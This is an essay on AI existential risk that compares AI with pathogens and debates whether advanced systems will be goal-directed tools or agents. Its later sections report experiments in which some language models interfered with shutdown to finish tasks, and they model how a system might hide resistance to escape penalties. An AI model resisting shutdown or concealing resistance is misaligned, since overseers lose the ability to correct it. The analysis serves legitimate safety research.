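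The author illustrates this by modifying a thought experiment that Bostrom made famous. In Bostrom's version, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible works out that it can use all available matter, including people, and does so. The author's machine is extremely good at production but has no strategic awareness and does not plan. The author calls it a "planning zombie", after the philosophers' imaginary beings that behave like people without being conscious. A person, P, supplies what the machine lacks. P divides the project into steps the machine can carry out, makes the critical decisions, hides the work from anyone who might interfere, and uses the machine on an ever larger scale to gain power. In the end P rules, and everyone else has permanently lost control of the future. By Bostrom's definition this is an existential disaster even if nobody dies.

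Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, was a real weapon that depended on people in this way. It sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The worm had no goals, and its makers provided years of planning and detailed intelligence. The essay imagines a state intelligence agency doing the same with an AI system that excels at hacking, manipulation and strategic analysis.

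The imagined agency's system, which could analyse strategy and manipulate people better than any human, would need a good model of how people gain and lose power. Such a model is most of what Carlsmith means by strategic awareness, so the system could more plausibly lack objectives of its own than strategic awareness. The example also involves a person who wants power rather than a machine with the goal of making paperclips, and a person who wants to rule has some reason to keep other people alive. It therefore supports a fear of permanent tyranny better than a fear of extinction. It still establishes the main point, because the machine doesn't need any goals of its own.

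One objection is that this only moves the agency from the machine to the person, since person and machine together still have every property on Carlsmith's list. The author answers that where the agency lies matters for three reasons. Preventing misuse is a job for police, regulators and treaties, but preventing a machine from acquiring bad goals is a technical problem. People who direct a machine have to communicate with it and obtain resources, which investigators may notice. And one person can direct only a limited number of systems, whereas systems with their own goals would not have to wait for instructions.

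These are good reasons to distinguish the two cases, but someone defending the reply from goals can use all of them. The author has shown only that catastrophe does not require an AI system with goals, so it may still require some agent. Two of the three differences also make the human-directed case easier to control.

### Breadth and cheap copying

Another objection is that the modified example merely restates the dual-use worry long raised about nuclear physics and biology, that the same technology can serve both peaceful and destructive ends. The author replies that AI is unusually broad, that people can copy a finished system for almost nothing, and that it can keep improving. If that is right, a defender could answer the proves-too-much objection without mentioning goals.

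Ease of copying distinguishes AI from nuclear weapons more than from pathogens, because a virus copies itself without needing a computer. Pathogens also evolve, so the ability to improve doesn't clearly separate them from AI either. The two do differ in who can obtain them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that anyone can adapt an open AI model in private, outside any system of regulation, although developers' most powerful models are more likely to have the computing power to create something new.

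A pathogen can cause disease and not much else, while a single AI system might help with laboratory work, fraud, propaganda and computer attacks. One consequence, described in AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, is that a handful of people could attempt what once needed hundreds if AI could do most of the work. The need for many workers has always held back large projects that most people would refuse to join or would try to stop.

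Secrecy would also become easier. Suppose each person in a plot has a 5 per cent chance of giving it away, independently of the others. A plot of 100 people would then stay secret less than 1 per cent of the time, a plot of 20 about 36 per cent, and a plot of two about 90 per cent. AI Impacts adds that such arguments do not establish how large the effect would be, and that AI should also speed up defensive work.

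Breadth is therefore a second way for a defender to distinguish AI from biotechnology. But it explains only why more people could do more kinds of harm. Like commercial incentives, it doesn't explain why the harm would be hard to stop.

### The limits of human attackers

Defenders can also accept that people supply goals to a pathogen but argue that they do so badly. Very few people want to destroy humanity. The Irregular Warfare Initiative lists apocalyptic belief, despair about the environment and a wish to end all suffering as possible motives for doing so. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) acknowledge in *Existential Terrorism* that several violent groups have shown an interest in causing existential harm, but find that their ambition has "vastly outweighed their capability".

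The rarity of people who would release a pandemic pathogen protects everyone else only while the skill to do it is also rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100 million would release one if they could, or 80 people in a world of eight billion. If one person in 10,000 has the necessary skill, and skill is no more common among the 80, the expected number of capable attackers is 0.008. If AI gave the skill to one person in 100, the expected number would rise a hundredfold to 0.8 without anyone becoming more malicious.

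Skill may not be spread evenly among attackers. In passages from *The Adolescence of Technology* that Axios quotes, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says many terrorists are relatively well educated, but most individual attackers are disturbed people. He says the unskilled ones might have gained most from AI.

Unlike human malice, a machine's goals could multiply through copying. If a developer accidentally trained a system to have a dangerous goal and then sold a million copies, all of them might have that goal.

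Human attackers are also limited by their attention. Aum's leaders dropped one scheme for another, and about a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the crimes themselves, while many of the rank and file probably did not know what they were helping with. Human attackers also have to sleep and trust one another. AI might remove such limits if attackers could hand over the planning as well as the labour, but they would then be relying on a system that plans, rather than on human planning alone.

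People may also respond to threats. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports on an analysis that recommends denying lone attackers the information and materials they need, but deterring states, which can mostly obtain both anyway. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND also recommends combining deterrence with restricting access, screening materials and detecting misuse.

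Aum's history partly supports deterrence. The arrests of 1990 made the cult close its facilities for a time, and Bleek thinks the lack of consequences for its earlier crimes emboldened it. But an attacker who is irrational, as Amodei fears, may not respond to threats at all. Threats might also restrain an AI system, but governments know roughly what people fear losing and would have less idea how to threaten a system with unfamiliar goals.

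A contagious pathogen can kill the people who release it, which gives most attackers a reason for restraint, including any government that wants its country to survive. Attackers might vaccinate themselves, but they could not be sure that the vaccine would work against later variants. This danger does not deter people who accept their own death, such as someone who wants to end all suffering by ending human life. It may also fail to deter people who expect their group to survive, as Aum's leaders expected of their followers. Vulnerability to the disease therefore does little to restrain those who want extinction, who matter most when assessing the risk of existential catastrophe. An AI system could not catch the disease, although for now it would depend on people to run power stations and make chips.

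The most important limit is that attackers cannot direct a virus after releasing it, for example by telling it to avoid a quarantined city or to wait until a vaccination campaign is over. They can prepare for some countermeasures beforehand and respond to others by releasing a second strain or sabotaging a vaccine factory. To respond, however, they must remain free and keep working while governments look for them. If police arrest them, the epidemic may continue, but nobody will be planning how to overcome further countermeasures.

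An AI system that had goals of its own would be both the hazard and the planner. Destroying the system would end both, but any surviving copy could go on planning, and arresting its makers would not stop it.

### AI that helps people to make pathogens

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial so far of how much AI helps unskilled people in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together imitate the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The models' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, were turned off.

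Four people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 per cent and 12 per cent. With so few successes in either group, the trial could not rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a small disadvantage. People with language models got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

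The trial was both easier and harder than a real attempt would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, but they were novices and could work only in scheduled sessions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. One of the trial's researchers, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), says the trial lowered several people's estimates of present risk but tested only one threat. The researcher adds that studies of expert teams will be much harder to run. For existential risk, expert teams are probably a greater concern than novices.

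Knowledge seems easier to pass on than manual skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet.

Bad advice from language models helped hold the laboratory novices back, so the poor manual skill suggested by the two studies is not the full explanation. In November, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reported in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* on their review of the participants' notebooks and conversations. In one task, the original analysis credited 56 people in the language-model group with choosing the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had started the practical stage with a combination of materials and method that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, which is 41 per cent of the 29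 but only 21 per cent of the 56. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. This is a reason to expect more help from newer models, but confirming it would take another trial, and nobody seems to have published a comparable one with 2026 models.

In these studies, people set the goals and AI served as an adviser. The two hazards overlap more completely if an AI agent chooses the steps itself. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project on its own, but warns that an agent with a broad research objective and weak supervision might take dangerous steps that nobody requested. Such a case would involve a pathogen but still count as an AI risk, because the agent would have done the planning.

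### What the fifth premise can still claim

The fifth premise is false in its original form, because a determined group can spread a pathogen for a purpose. Drexler recognised that a molecular assembler could also be used this way. The premise still holds in a narrower form. A pathogen or assembler can only serve the goals of some other agent, whereas an advanced AI system might have its own. The table compares the cases by who does the planning and how long the planning can continue.

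| Hazard | Who plans | How long the planning can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen released by accident | Nobody | Not at all |
| Pathogen released by a determined group | The group | While its members are free to act |
| AI system without goals, directed by a group | The group, perhaps with the system's advice | While its members are free and control the system |
| AI system with goals of its own | The system | While any copy is running |

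The narrower premise still allows people to treat AI differently because of its goals, since the difference affects what they have to find and stop. But it gives no reason to think that a group armed with a pathogen is less dangerous than an AI system, particularly if the pathogen can do its damage after the group is in prison. Under this premise, an AI system with no goals of its own would belong with the pathogen, however capable it was, because its danger would depend on the people using it.

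## The objection that AI systems are tools

Critics of the reply from goals say that AI systems are tools, so any danger comes from the people who use them. If that stays true as the systems improve, the second premise of the reply is false, and AI poses the same kind of risk as biotechnology and nanotechnology.

The objection combines three claims: that present AI systems have no goals, that future ones need not have any, and that defenders assume a difference between AI and other technologies when they should demonstrate it. Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. A critic could be wrong about present systems but right that defenders have argued badly for their premise. It may also be possible to build very capable systems without goals, even if nobody chooses to.

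### Three senses of "tool"

"Tool" can mean a system that acts only on request, one that has no objective beyond its user's, or one that makes no plans about the people in charge of it. A system can be a tool in one sense but not another.

| System | Acts only on request | Has no objective beyond its user's | Makes no plans about the people in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
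| Robot vacuum cleaner on a timer | No | Yes | Yes |
| System that disables its off switch to finish an assigned task | Yes | Yes, if the task is all that counts | No |
| Question-answering system that slants its answers to gain influence | Yes | No | No |

The second premise is about the last column, because it requires advanced systems to plan with a model that includes their operators. A system does not need a goal of its own to resist. The system in the earlier worked example disabled its off switch even though its only goal was the task it was given.

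One could object that such a system is not serving its users, who presumably also want to be able to stop it. But then to have no objective beyond its users', a system must give weight to their freedom to change their minds as well as to the task they assigned, which is a demanding condition. Developers choose the objectives they train for, but that does not show that the resulting systems meet this condition.

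### Calculating without acting

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tools in a critique of the Singularity Institute, the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked. The discussion post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument. His main example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver may take it, change the settings or ignore it. Google Maps has no goal of getting the driver to take a particular route, so tricking the driver would serve no purpose.

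Karnofsky describes the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference between two sets of instructions:

A tool and an agent both calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The tool then explains the result to the user, while the agent carries out the action.

A tool and an agent can perform the same calculation. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action that follows, they can have the program report its result instead of acting on it. Karnofsky thought they could do this with nearly all modern software, and that a tool should therefore be the default picture of advanced AI. He distinguished a tool from an "oracle", which others had described as a system that has a goal and answers questions from inside a box. An oracle might slant its answers to get out, but a tool would have no goal that slanted answers could serve.

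*Tools versus agents* describes a program that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent that preferred the first plan would carry it out, whereas the user of a tool would read it and refuse. The calculation is equally bad in both cases, so the tool is safe only if somebody reads and understands its plans. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern repeats a warning that a tool's summary of its plan might leave out the drawback that matters most to people, and adds that users check less as they come to trust a tool. A disastrous plan could get through this way, but, as with an error in an engineering manual, no opponent would be working to keep people from noticing and correcting it.

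The fact that the two steps are easy to separate also helps Karnofsky's opponents. If programmers can replace "carry it out" with "explain it", they can also do the reverse, as several readers of the 2012 post pointed out. Karnofsky had considered that a team might build an agent to get ahead of its rivals. He answered that such a team would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the remedy was security against reckless people rather than a theory of how to give machines safe goals. This may be good advice, but in giving it he accepts that the agents forecast in premise 2 might exist.

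Language models only partly fit his picture. Developers have turned them into agents, so the last step was indeed easy to change. But the calculation is much harder to inspect than he hoped. Unlike a route planner, which can list its routes and their scores, a language model does not ordinarily keep a list of possible actions for its user to read.

### Advanced AI as a collection of services

Drexler, who had earlier warned about runaway assemblers, describes advanced AI without a dangerous agent at its centre. In a talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he says people used to imagine advanced AI as a rational agent because the only intelligent systems they knew were people. By 2018 they could look instead at real AI systems, which performed tasks in limited time with limited resources. He calls these tasks services. He expects AI to surpass people at one service after another, including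 developing new services, until it can do everything people now expect from a single general machine.

Drexler's example of superhuman ability without agency is translation. To translate a chemistry book extremely well, a system would need to know chemistry, history and a good deal about human motives, but it would still be a mathematical function that turns one string of characters into another. He thinks any account of advanced AI should allow for such a system.

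When asked at what point a service becomes an agent, he said that many services already are, starting with self-driving cars. But he expects agents to have bounded tasks and people to keep the larger decisions, because people will not want to give up their power. A military commander might ask for several plans that make different trade-offs between harm to the enemy, civilian deaths and international opinion, and then choose one.

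Bounded tasks reduce the reason to resist, as the worked example showed, but they do not remove it. The other half of Drexler's argument depends on how people behave. He says people will have time to choose because strategy unfolds slowly, which is plausible for a military campaign but less so for defending a computer network against an attack that takes seconds.

Carlsmith raises the further difficulty that several services can together form an agent. He imagines a company that replaces its chief executive with several systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, another judges whether people would find them legal and ethical, and another divides the chosen plan into jobs. None of these systems is trying to increase the company's earnings, but together they plan for that purpose with a good understanding of the world. He adds that people could do some of the jobs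 themselves, including oversight, which could be a useful check. Dividing the work therefore makes control easier but doesn't guarantee it.

Drexler also worries about some AI agents. He says a system with unrestricted internet access that learned by trial and error to make money could produce "nasty scenarios". He is more concerned about people who use AI, because he thinks they will understand how to avoid the attention of intelligence agencies sooner than AI agents will. On his view, much of the danger from AI comes from people who misuse it, as with a deliberately released pathogen.

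### Pressure to build agents

Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents in any competitive setting. His first reason is that a person who has to approve every step slows the work down, and this matters more as the machine improves. Suppose a job takes ten minutes, nine for the machine and one for the person. Removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If the machine becomes a hundred times faster, its part takes 5.4 seconds and the whole job takes about 65 seconds. Removing the person then makes the job about twelve times faster.

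People may also make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which human players team up with chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the humans mainly chose among moves that programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

The second reason is that agents may be better at thinking as well as acting, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run next and how long to work on a question. Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, since an agent can always restrict itself to answering questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. Gwern admits that a reader could accept this and still think the two are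 equally intelligent.

The proof compares only how well the systems perform and leaves out the harm an agent's mistakes would cause. An airline might prefer a slightly slower system that never acts without permission. Gwern also defines actions broadly enough to include a program choosing which part of an image to examine more closely. A program can do that without any notion of a human operator, so even if agency in this broad sense is an advantage, the kind that premise 2 requires may not be. Carlsmith argues more directly that people want help with business, politics and war, and that a system that understands who has power over what will be better at these.

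Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that the useful kind of goal-directed behaviour is the dangerous kind. She imagines a series of thermostats. The simplest switches the heating on and off, and a better one also controls the windows. The most extreme takes every opportunity to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, including upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. This thermostat comes close to maximising a utility function, which means always doing what best promotes one fixed ranking of outcomes. Controlling almost anything that could affect the room would help such a system meet its goal.

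Grace thinks a large range of useful systems may not be highly goal-directed. A household robot could reliably tidy a house by following very many rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". Because it would not be searching for ways to make the house tidy, it would not find strange new ones. Buyers want to give a system an objective and have it work out the steps, which favours some goal-directedness. But if highly goal-directed systems tend to do damage, buyers have a reason to choose less goal-directed ones. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

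This is a good objection to the claim that competition will produce relentless maximisers. But Grace points out that buyers will probably choose more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on other people. A system also doesn't have to be a maximiser to resist shutdown. The one in the worked example only had to compare two options. Grace's household robot wouldn't resist, because it doesn't compare options at all, so the question is how much of the work people want done could be left to robots like it.

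### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) presents the best-known recent version of the view that AI is a tool. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They offer their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription for how people should treat it. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises the thesis as saying that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

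The claim that people should keep AI under control does not show that they will. They may have excellent reasons to do so and still fail, or decide that it costs too much. The prediction that they will needs its own support, part of which is that organisations adopt new technology slowly. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, Narayanan and Kapoor also expect controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work.

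The critic oliviahelens objects to the inference from "impacts arrive gradually" to the conclusion that AI is continuous with past technologies and therefore normal. The objection is reasonable for the part of the argument that rests on slow adoption, because a technology can spread slowly and still differ in kind from earlier ones. However, slow adoption does give people more time to notice faults while the systems are still easy to switch off.

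The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Narayanan and Kapoor helped write a paper proposing that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. An unreliable agent would be bad at carrying out a long plan of resistance, but it might also be hard to predict.

In May, Google claimed that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, at a cost of $916.92 for 2.6 billion tokens (the units of text that a language model processes). Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, criticised the claim because the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines and Google had released neither the code nor the records of the run. Even so, they concluded that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods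 with little or no human help.

If a tool is something that acts only on request, systems that work like this are no longer tools, unless one request can cover everything they do afterwards. This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose case depends on whether people can stay in control, but it makes the route planner a poor model of the systems companies now want to sell.

### Indifference to being switched off

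The philosopher Maarten Boudry defends the claim about present systems in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, published by Human Progress. HAL is the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. Boudry thinks the argument from instrumental convergence treats machines as if they had evolved. Natural selection gave animals goals that persist from one situation to the next, and survival comes before most of them. A chess program has a "goal" only within one game and will not resist being unplugged just before checkmate. Language models, he says, "remain completely indifferent to being interrupted or shut down".

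The chess program is weak evidence because it has no representation of the plug, and so nothing to be indifferent about. Language models are a better test. A reader of the essay cited experiments in which some of them interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Boudry said in his answers at Human Progress that the same models complied when the wording changed, which suggested role-play rather than a stable drive to survive. The reader replied that a model could be less than *completely* indifferent without a stable drive. Boudry accepted this but denied that the model "cares" about being switched off.

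The argument from goal-directed agency requires only that machines choose actions roughly as a planner does, not that they care about anything. If a model role-playing a blackmailer really sends the threat, knowing that it was role-playing doesn't help the recipient, and Boudry himself warns against giving today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts. His point about stability is more important, because a system that drops its role when the wording changes is unlikely to keep up a long campaign against the people trying to correct it.

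For future systems, Boudry recommends goals that apply only while the system is running and always give way to further instructions. He also suggests a rule that any resistance reduces the system's reward to zero. In the worked example, disabling the switch would then be worth 0 instead of 0.95, so the system would leave it alone. But the rule depends on somebody detecting the resistance. If the chance of detection is *q*, and the system pursues only its reward, disabling the switch is worth (1 − *q*) × 0.95. Leaving the switch alone, which is worth 0.70, is better only if *q* is above about 26 per cent. The rule would not deter a system that expected to hide its resistance, and a system that had learned to pursue the task itself might ignore the lost reward.

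Boudry says that a system able to take over the world would need long-term planning and dispositions that are consistent across situations, and that he would call such a system's goals genuine. He denies that greater intelligence would automatically bring these traits. But he expects a drive to survive in AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human supervision, as animals and weeds do, and he thinks self-replicating AI should probably be banned. His disagreement with defenders is therefore mainly about what developers will build and what training will produce.

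Carlsmith would have agreed with much of this in 2021, when he thought that existing systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both, and that this might be a clue to which systems would matter economically. He estimated a chance of about 65 per cent that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build capable systems with both. He also warned that people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities a machine will need for a task. For example, he found it unclear whether language models that wrote complex code used the high-level planning one might have expected the task to require. His argument was about later systems, so evidence that those of 2021 were tools does not count against it.

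### A design without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) accepts the critics' point that advanced AI need not have goals, but also the defenders' point that current methods tend to produce them. Developers train language models to imitate writing by people who wanted to survive and sometimes lied. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the system for results and can teach it to pursue whatever earns the reward. Either method can lead a system to protect itself even if no one intended it to.

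Their alternative is "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains the world instead of acting on it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. A human scientist could use it to choose experiments. It could also check an AI agent's proposed actions and block any that were too likely to cause harm.

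A system that only makes predictions can still affect the world. A forecast that a candidate will win an election may change how people vote, and a system rewarded for accurate forecasts could learn to make forecasts that cause the outcomes they predict. Bengio and colleagues propose to prevent this with a training objective that doesn't depend on the system's effects in the world. The system could also make its predictions for an imagined world in which it does not exist.

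This proposal is more careful than Karnofsky's, which was to leave out the instruction to act, because it treats hidden goals as a possible result of training that designers have to prevent. However, it was a research plan in 2025, and its firmest guarantees apply only as computing power grows without limit. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a user could turn the finished system into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to reach a goal, following its answer and reporting the result. A short program could do the same. Even a true tool might therefore need safeguards and laws to prevent it from being turned into an agent.

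### Who has to show what

Karnofsky made an early version of the complaint that defenders assume what they should demonstrate. He quoted Omohundro's 2008 paper, which defines an artificial intelligence as a system that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". Karnofsky was right to object, because this definition makes the second premise true of every system it covers but leaves open whether the systems people build will meet it. The later arguments from incentives and training are better because they give reasons to expect goals, and critics can dispute those reasons.

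An essay posted in 2026 takes the complaint much further. It says that arguments for AI risk depend on the premise that AI is different, and that people derive this premise from the concept of intelligence rather than from observation. In its account, believers respond to the record of earlier technologies by saying that superintelligence has no precedent, respond to obstacles by saying that enough intelligence would overcome them, and discount present systems because the claim is about future ones. The essay concludes that no observation could count against the premise. One reader answered that history is a good guide to how quickly a technology spreads but a poor guide to whether AI could disempower people, and that there may be no substitute for conceptual argument on the second question.

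The essay describes a real habit, and the word "sufficiently" in the short argument for AI risk encourages it. But the reply that appeals to goals can be argued without it. On that account, the difference would arise through planning with a model that includes the operators, and people can look for such planning.

Defenders of the distinction who forecast that advanced AI systems will plan to achieve goals need evidence for that forecast. A critic who says that no present system plans this way also needs evidence, since present systems vary and change quickly. To show that future systems *need not* have goals, a critic needs only a workable design without them, but this doesn't contradict the forecast unless people will choose that design over the alternatives.

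Defenders can answer the charge that their argument proves too much by pointing to a premise that is false of pathogens, even if nobody has shown that the premise is true of AI. A critic who finds the premise unsupported has a good reason to doubt the argument, but that is a separate objection that doesn't depend on the comparison with biotechnology.

The burden of proof may also differ between holding a belief and making policy. Kapoor and Narayanan say that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than restrictions based on demonstrated harm, especially when less restrictive measures are available. Bengio and colleagues argue for precaution when a harm could be extreme and its likelihood is unknown. They point out that people have applied this principle to research that gives pathogens new abilities, so here they welcome the parallel with biotechnology.

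For several of her doubts, Grace describes what the world might look like if the doubt were justified. Most demand would be for systems that transform an input in a known way, like the text and image generators of 2022. Companies could easily build systems without agency if they wanted to, and training would never produce an agent unexpectedly. AI systems would make business plans for a supermarket chain without trying anything outside the behaviour their designers intended. The commercial interest in agents since then counts against the first of these but not the others.

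The most telling evidence on the narrower claim about operators would come from capable agents on long tasks. It would count against the premise if agents that had learned how to prevent a shutdown, and had a clear opportunity, were no more likely to do so when the shutdown would stop them from finishing the task. This evidence would be stronger if the agents could not tell that they were being tested, or if researchers who examined their internal workings found no sign that they took their operators into account when choosing what to do. A defender who would treat disobedience as support for the premise has to treat such obedience as evidence against it. The defender could avoid this only by claiming that the systems recognise every test and hide what they would otherwise do, and should then say what evidence would reveal the concealment.

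## What tests and incidents show about current systems

Experiments on present systems cannot settle the second and third premises of the reply from goals, because one is a forecast about advanced AI and the other describes a tendency. Experiments can still make both more or less believable. If today's language models always stopped when asked, defenders of the reply would have to explain why later ones would be different. Critics have to explain why later models would not interfere with a shutdown if today's often do.

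Much of the dispute is about what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) call the first propensity and the second capability. A model that blocks a shutdown when a user tells it to has the capability, but it shows a propensity only if it also does so without being told to.

### How hard models work at a goal

A system that pursues its goals half-heartedly is less likely to overcome obstacles, including people. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness can't pick out half-heartedness, because a system that fails for lack of ability may score as low as one that hardly tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and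 capabilities to achieve a given goal", and score it like this:

> GD = (*A* − *R*) / (*F* − *R*)

*A* is how well the model does on average, *R* is how well it would do by acting at random, and *F* is how well it would do if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means no better than chance.

The researchers estimated *F* by separately testing each skill that a task requires. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, chosen from a set of three to five that were each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the readings were noisy, with a typical error of a tenth of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers recorded its errors and simulated which towers a model with those errors would choose.

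Suppose there are five blocks. Two picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 centimetres. If a model can measure well enough to build towers averaging 17 centimetres, but takes so few measurements in the real task that its towers average 16, it scores (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1, the score for full effort. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but didn't, and built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full effort. They scored high even on a task in which the software replaced one action in five with a random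 one and sometimes interrupted them with passages from Wikipedia. Encouragement in the instructions helped a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that effort is a fairly stable trait of a model.

These results are some evidence against the view that language models relentlessly pursue whatever goal they have. But Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursued the goals given in the instructions. Developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short and finish quickly, and a model that stopped measuring early may have been pursuing that aim instead. A low score can therefore mean weak pursuit of any goal or strong pursuit of a different one. Even a high score is limited evidence, because the test doesn't show whether a model takes account of its operators, which is the subject of the second premise.

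*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. It reports that an agent coped well when researchers changed its surroundings without making the task harder, and when the task required intermediate goals, but that irrelevant cues resembling goals affected it. The researchers also used probes, small programs that search a model's internal activity for particular information, to test whether information about the goal was present before and after the model reasoned. This method comes closer to Carlsmith's standard, which depends on how a system chooses as well as what it does. So far, researchers have used it to study how an agent handles a task, but not how it treats people who might interrupt that task.

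### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known experiment on interruption is *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. They ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems and run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned the model that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

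According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent in o3 and disappeared in GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. When they told Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task, it resisted 67 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 2 per cent only when they said that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

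In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) tried to explain the behaviour. Both work at Google DeepMind on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. They built a similar environment and read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before acting. They also varied the instructions and ran 1,000 trials of each version.

| Instructions and timing | Trials in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
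|---|---|
| Solve the problems; the shutdown message comes without warning | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe the model and replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has finished the task | 100% |

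The 7 per cent in the first row is the share of trials in which the model complied immediately. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted everything else as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early, so the model did not necessarily sabotage the other 93 per cent. Schlatter and colleagues counted only successful resistance, so the two sets of rates are not comparable.

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in all 500 trials of each of the last three versions. If a model failed in 3 of every 1,000 trials on average, about one in twenty batches of 1,000 trials would still contain no failures. The perfect scores therefore rule out frequent resistance in this environment but not rare resistance, and a popular model may face similar situations millions of times. Rajamanoharan and Nanda say that a larger sample or a modified environment might bring the behaviour back.

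Their explanation is that the original instructions were ambiguous. The user had asked the model to solve the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from doing so, and it was unclear which request mattered more. The model's written reasoning often suggested that it took the shutdown message for part of a puzzle. This possibility came up in a third of the failures under the original instructions, and in 89 per cent of the much smaller number of failures after an advance warning. One of the researchers compares this to an escape room in which a voice announces that picking up the next key will end the game early. A player might well assume that the real puzzle was how to get the key anyway.

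This explanation fits Gemini 2.5 Pro well, but Grok 4 less easily. Grok 4 still resisted in two thirds of trials when told to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task, an instruction that leaves little doubt about which request comes first. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test Grok 4. They tried the Palisade team's clarified instructions in their own environment and found that these worked less well than the ones they had written. They take this as more evidence that the behaviour depends heavily on wording.

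### Finishing a task and preserving oneself

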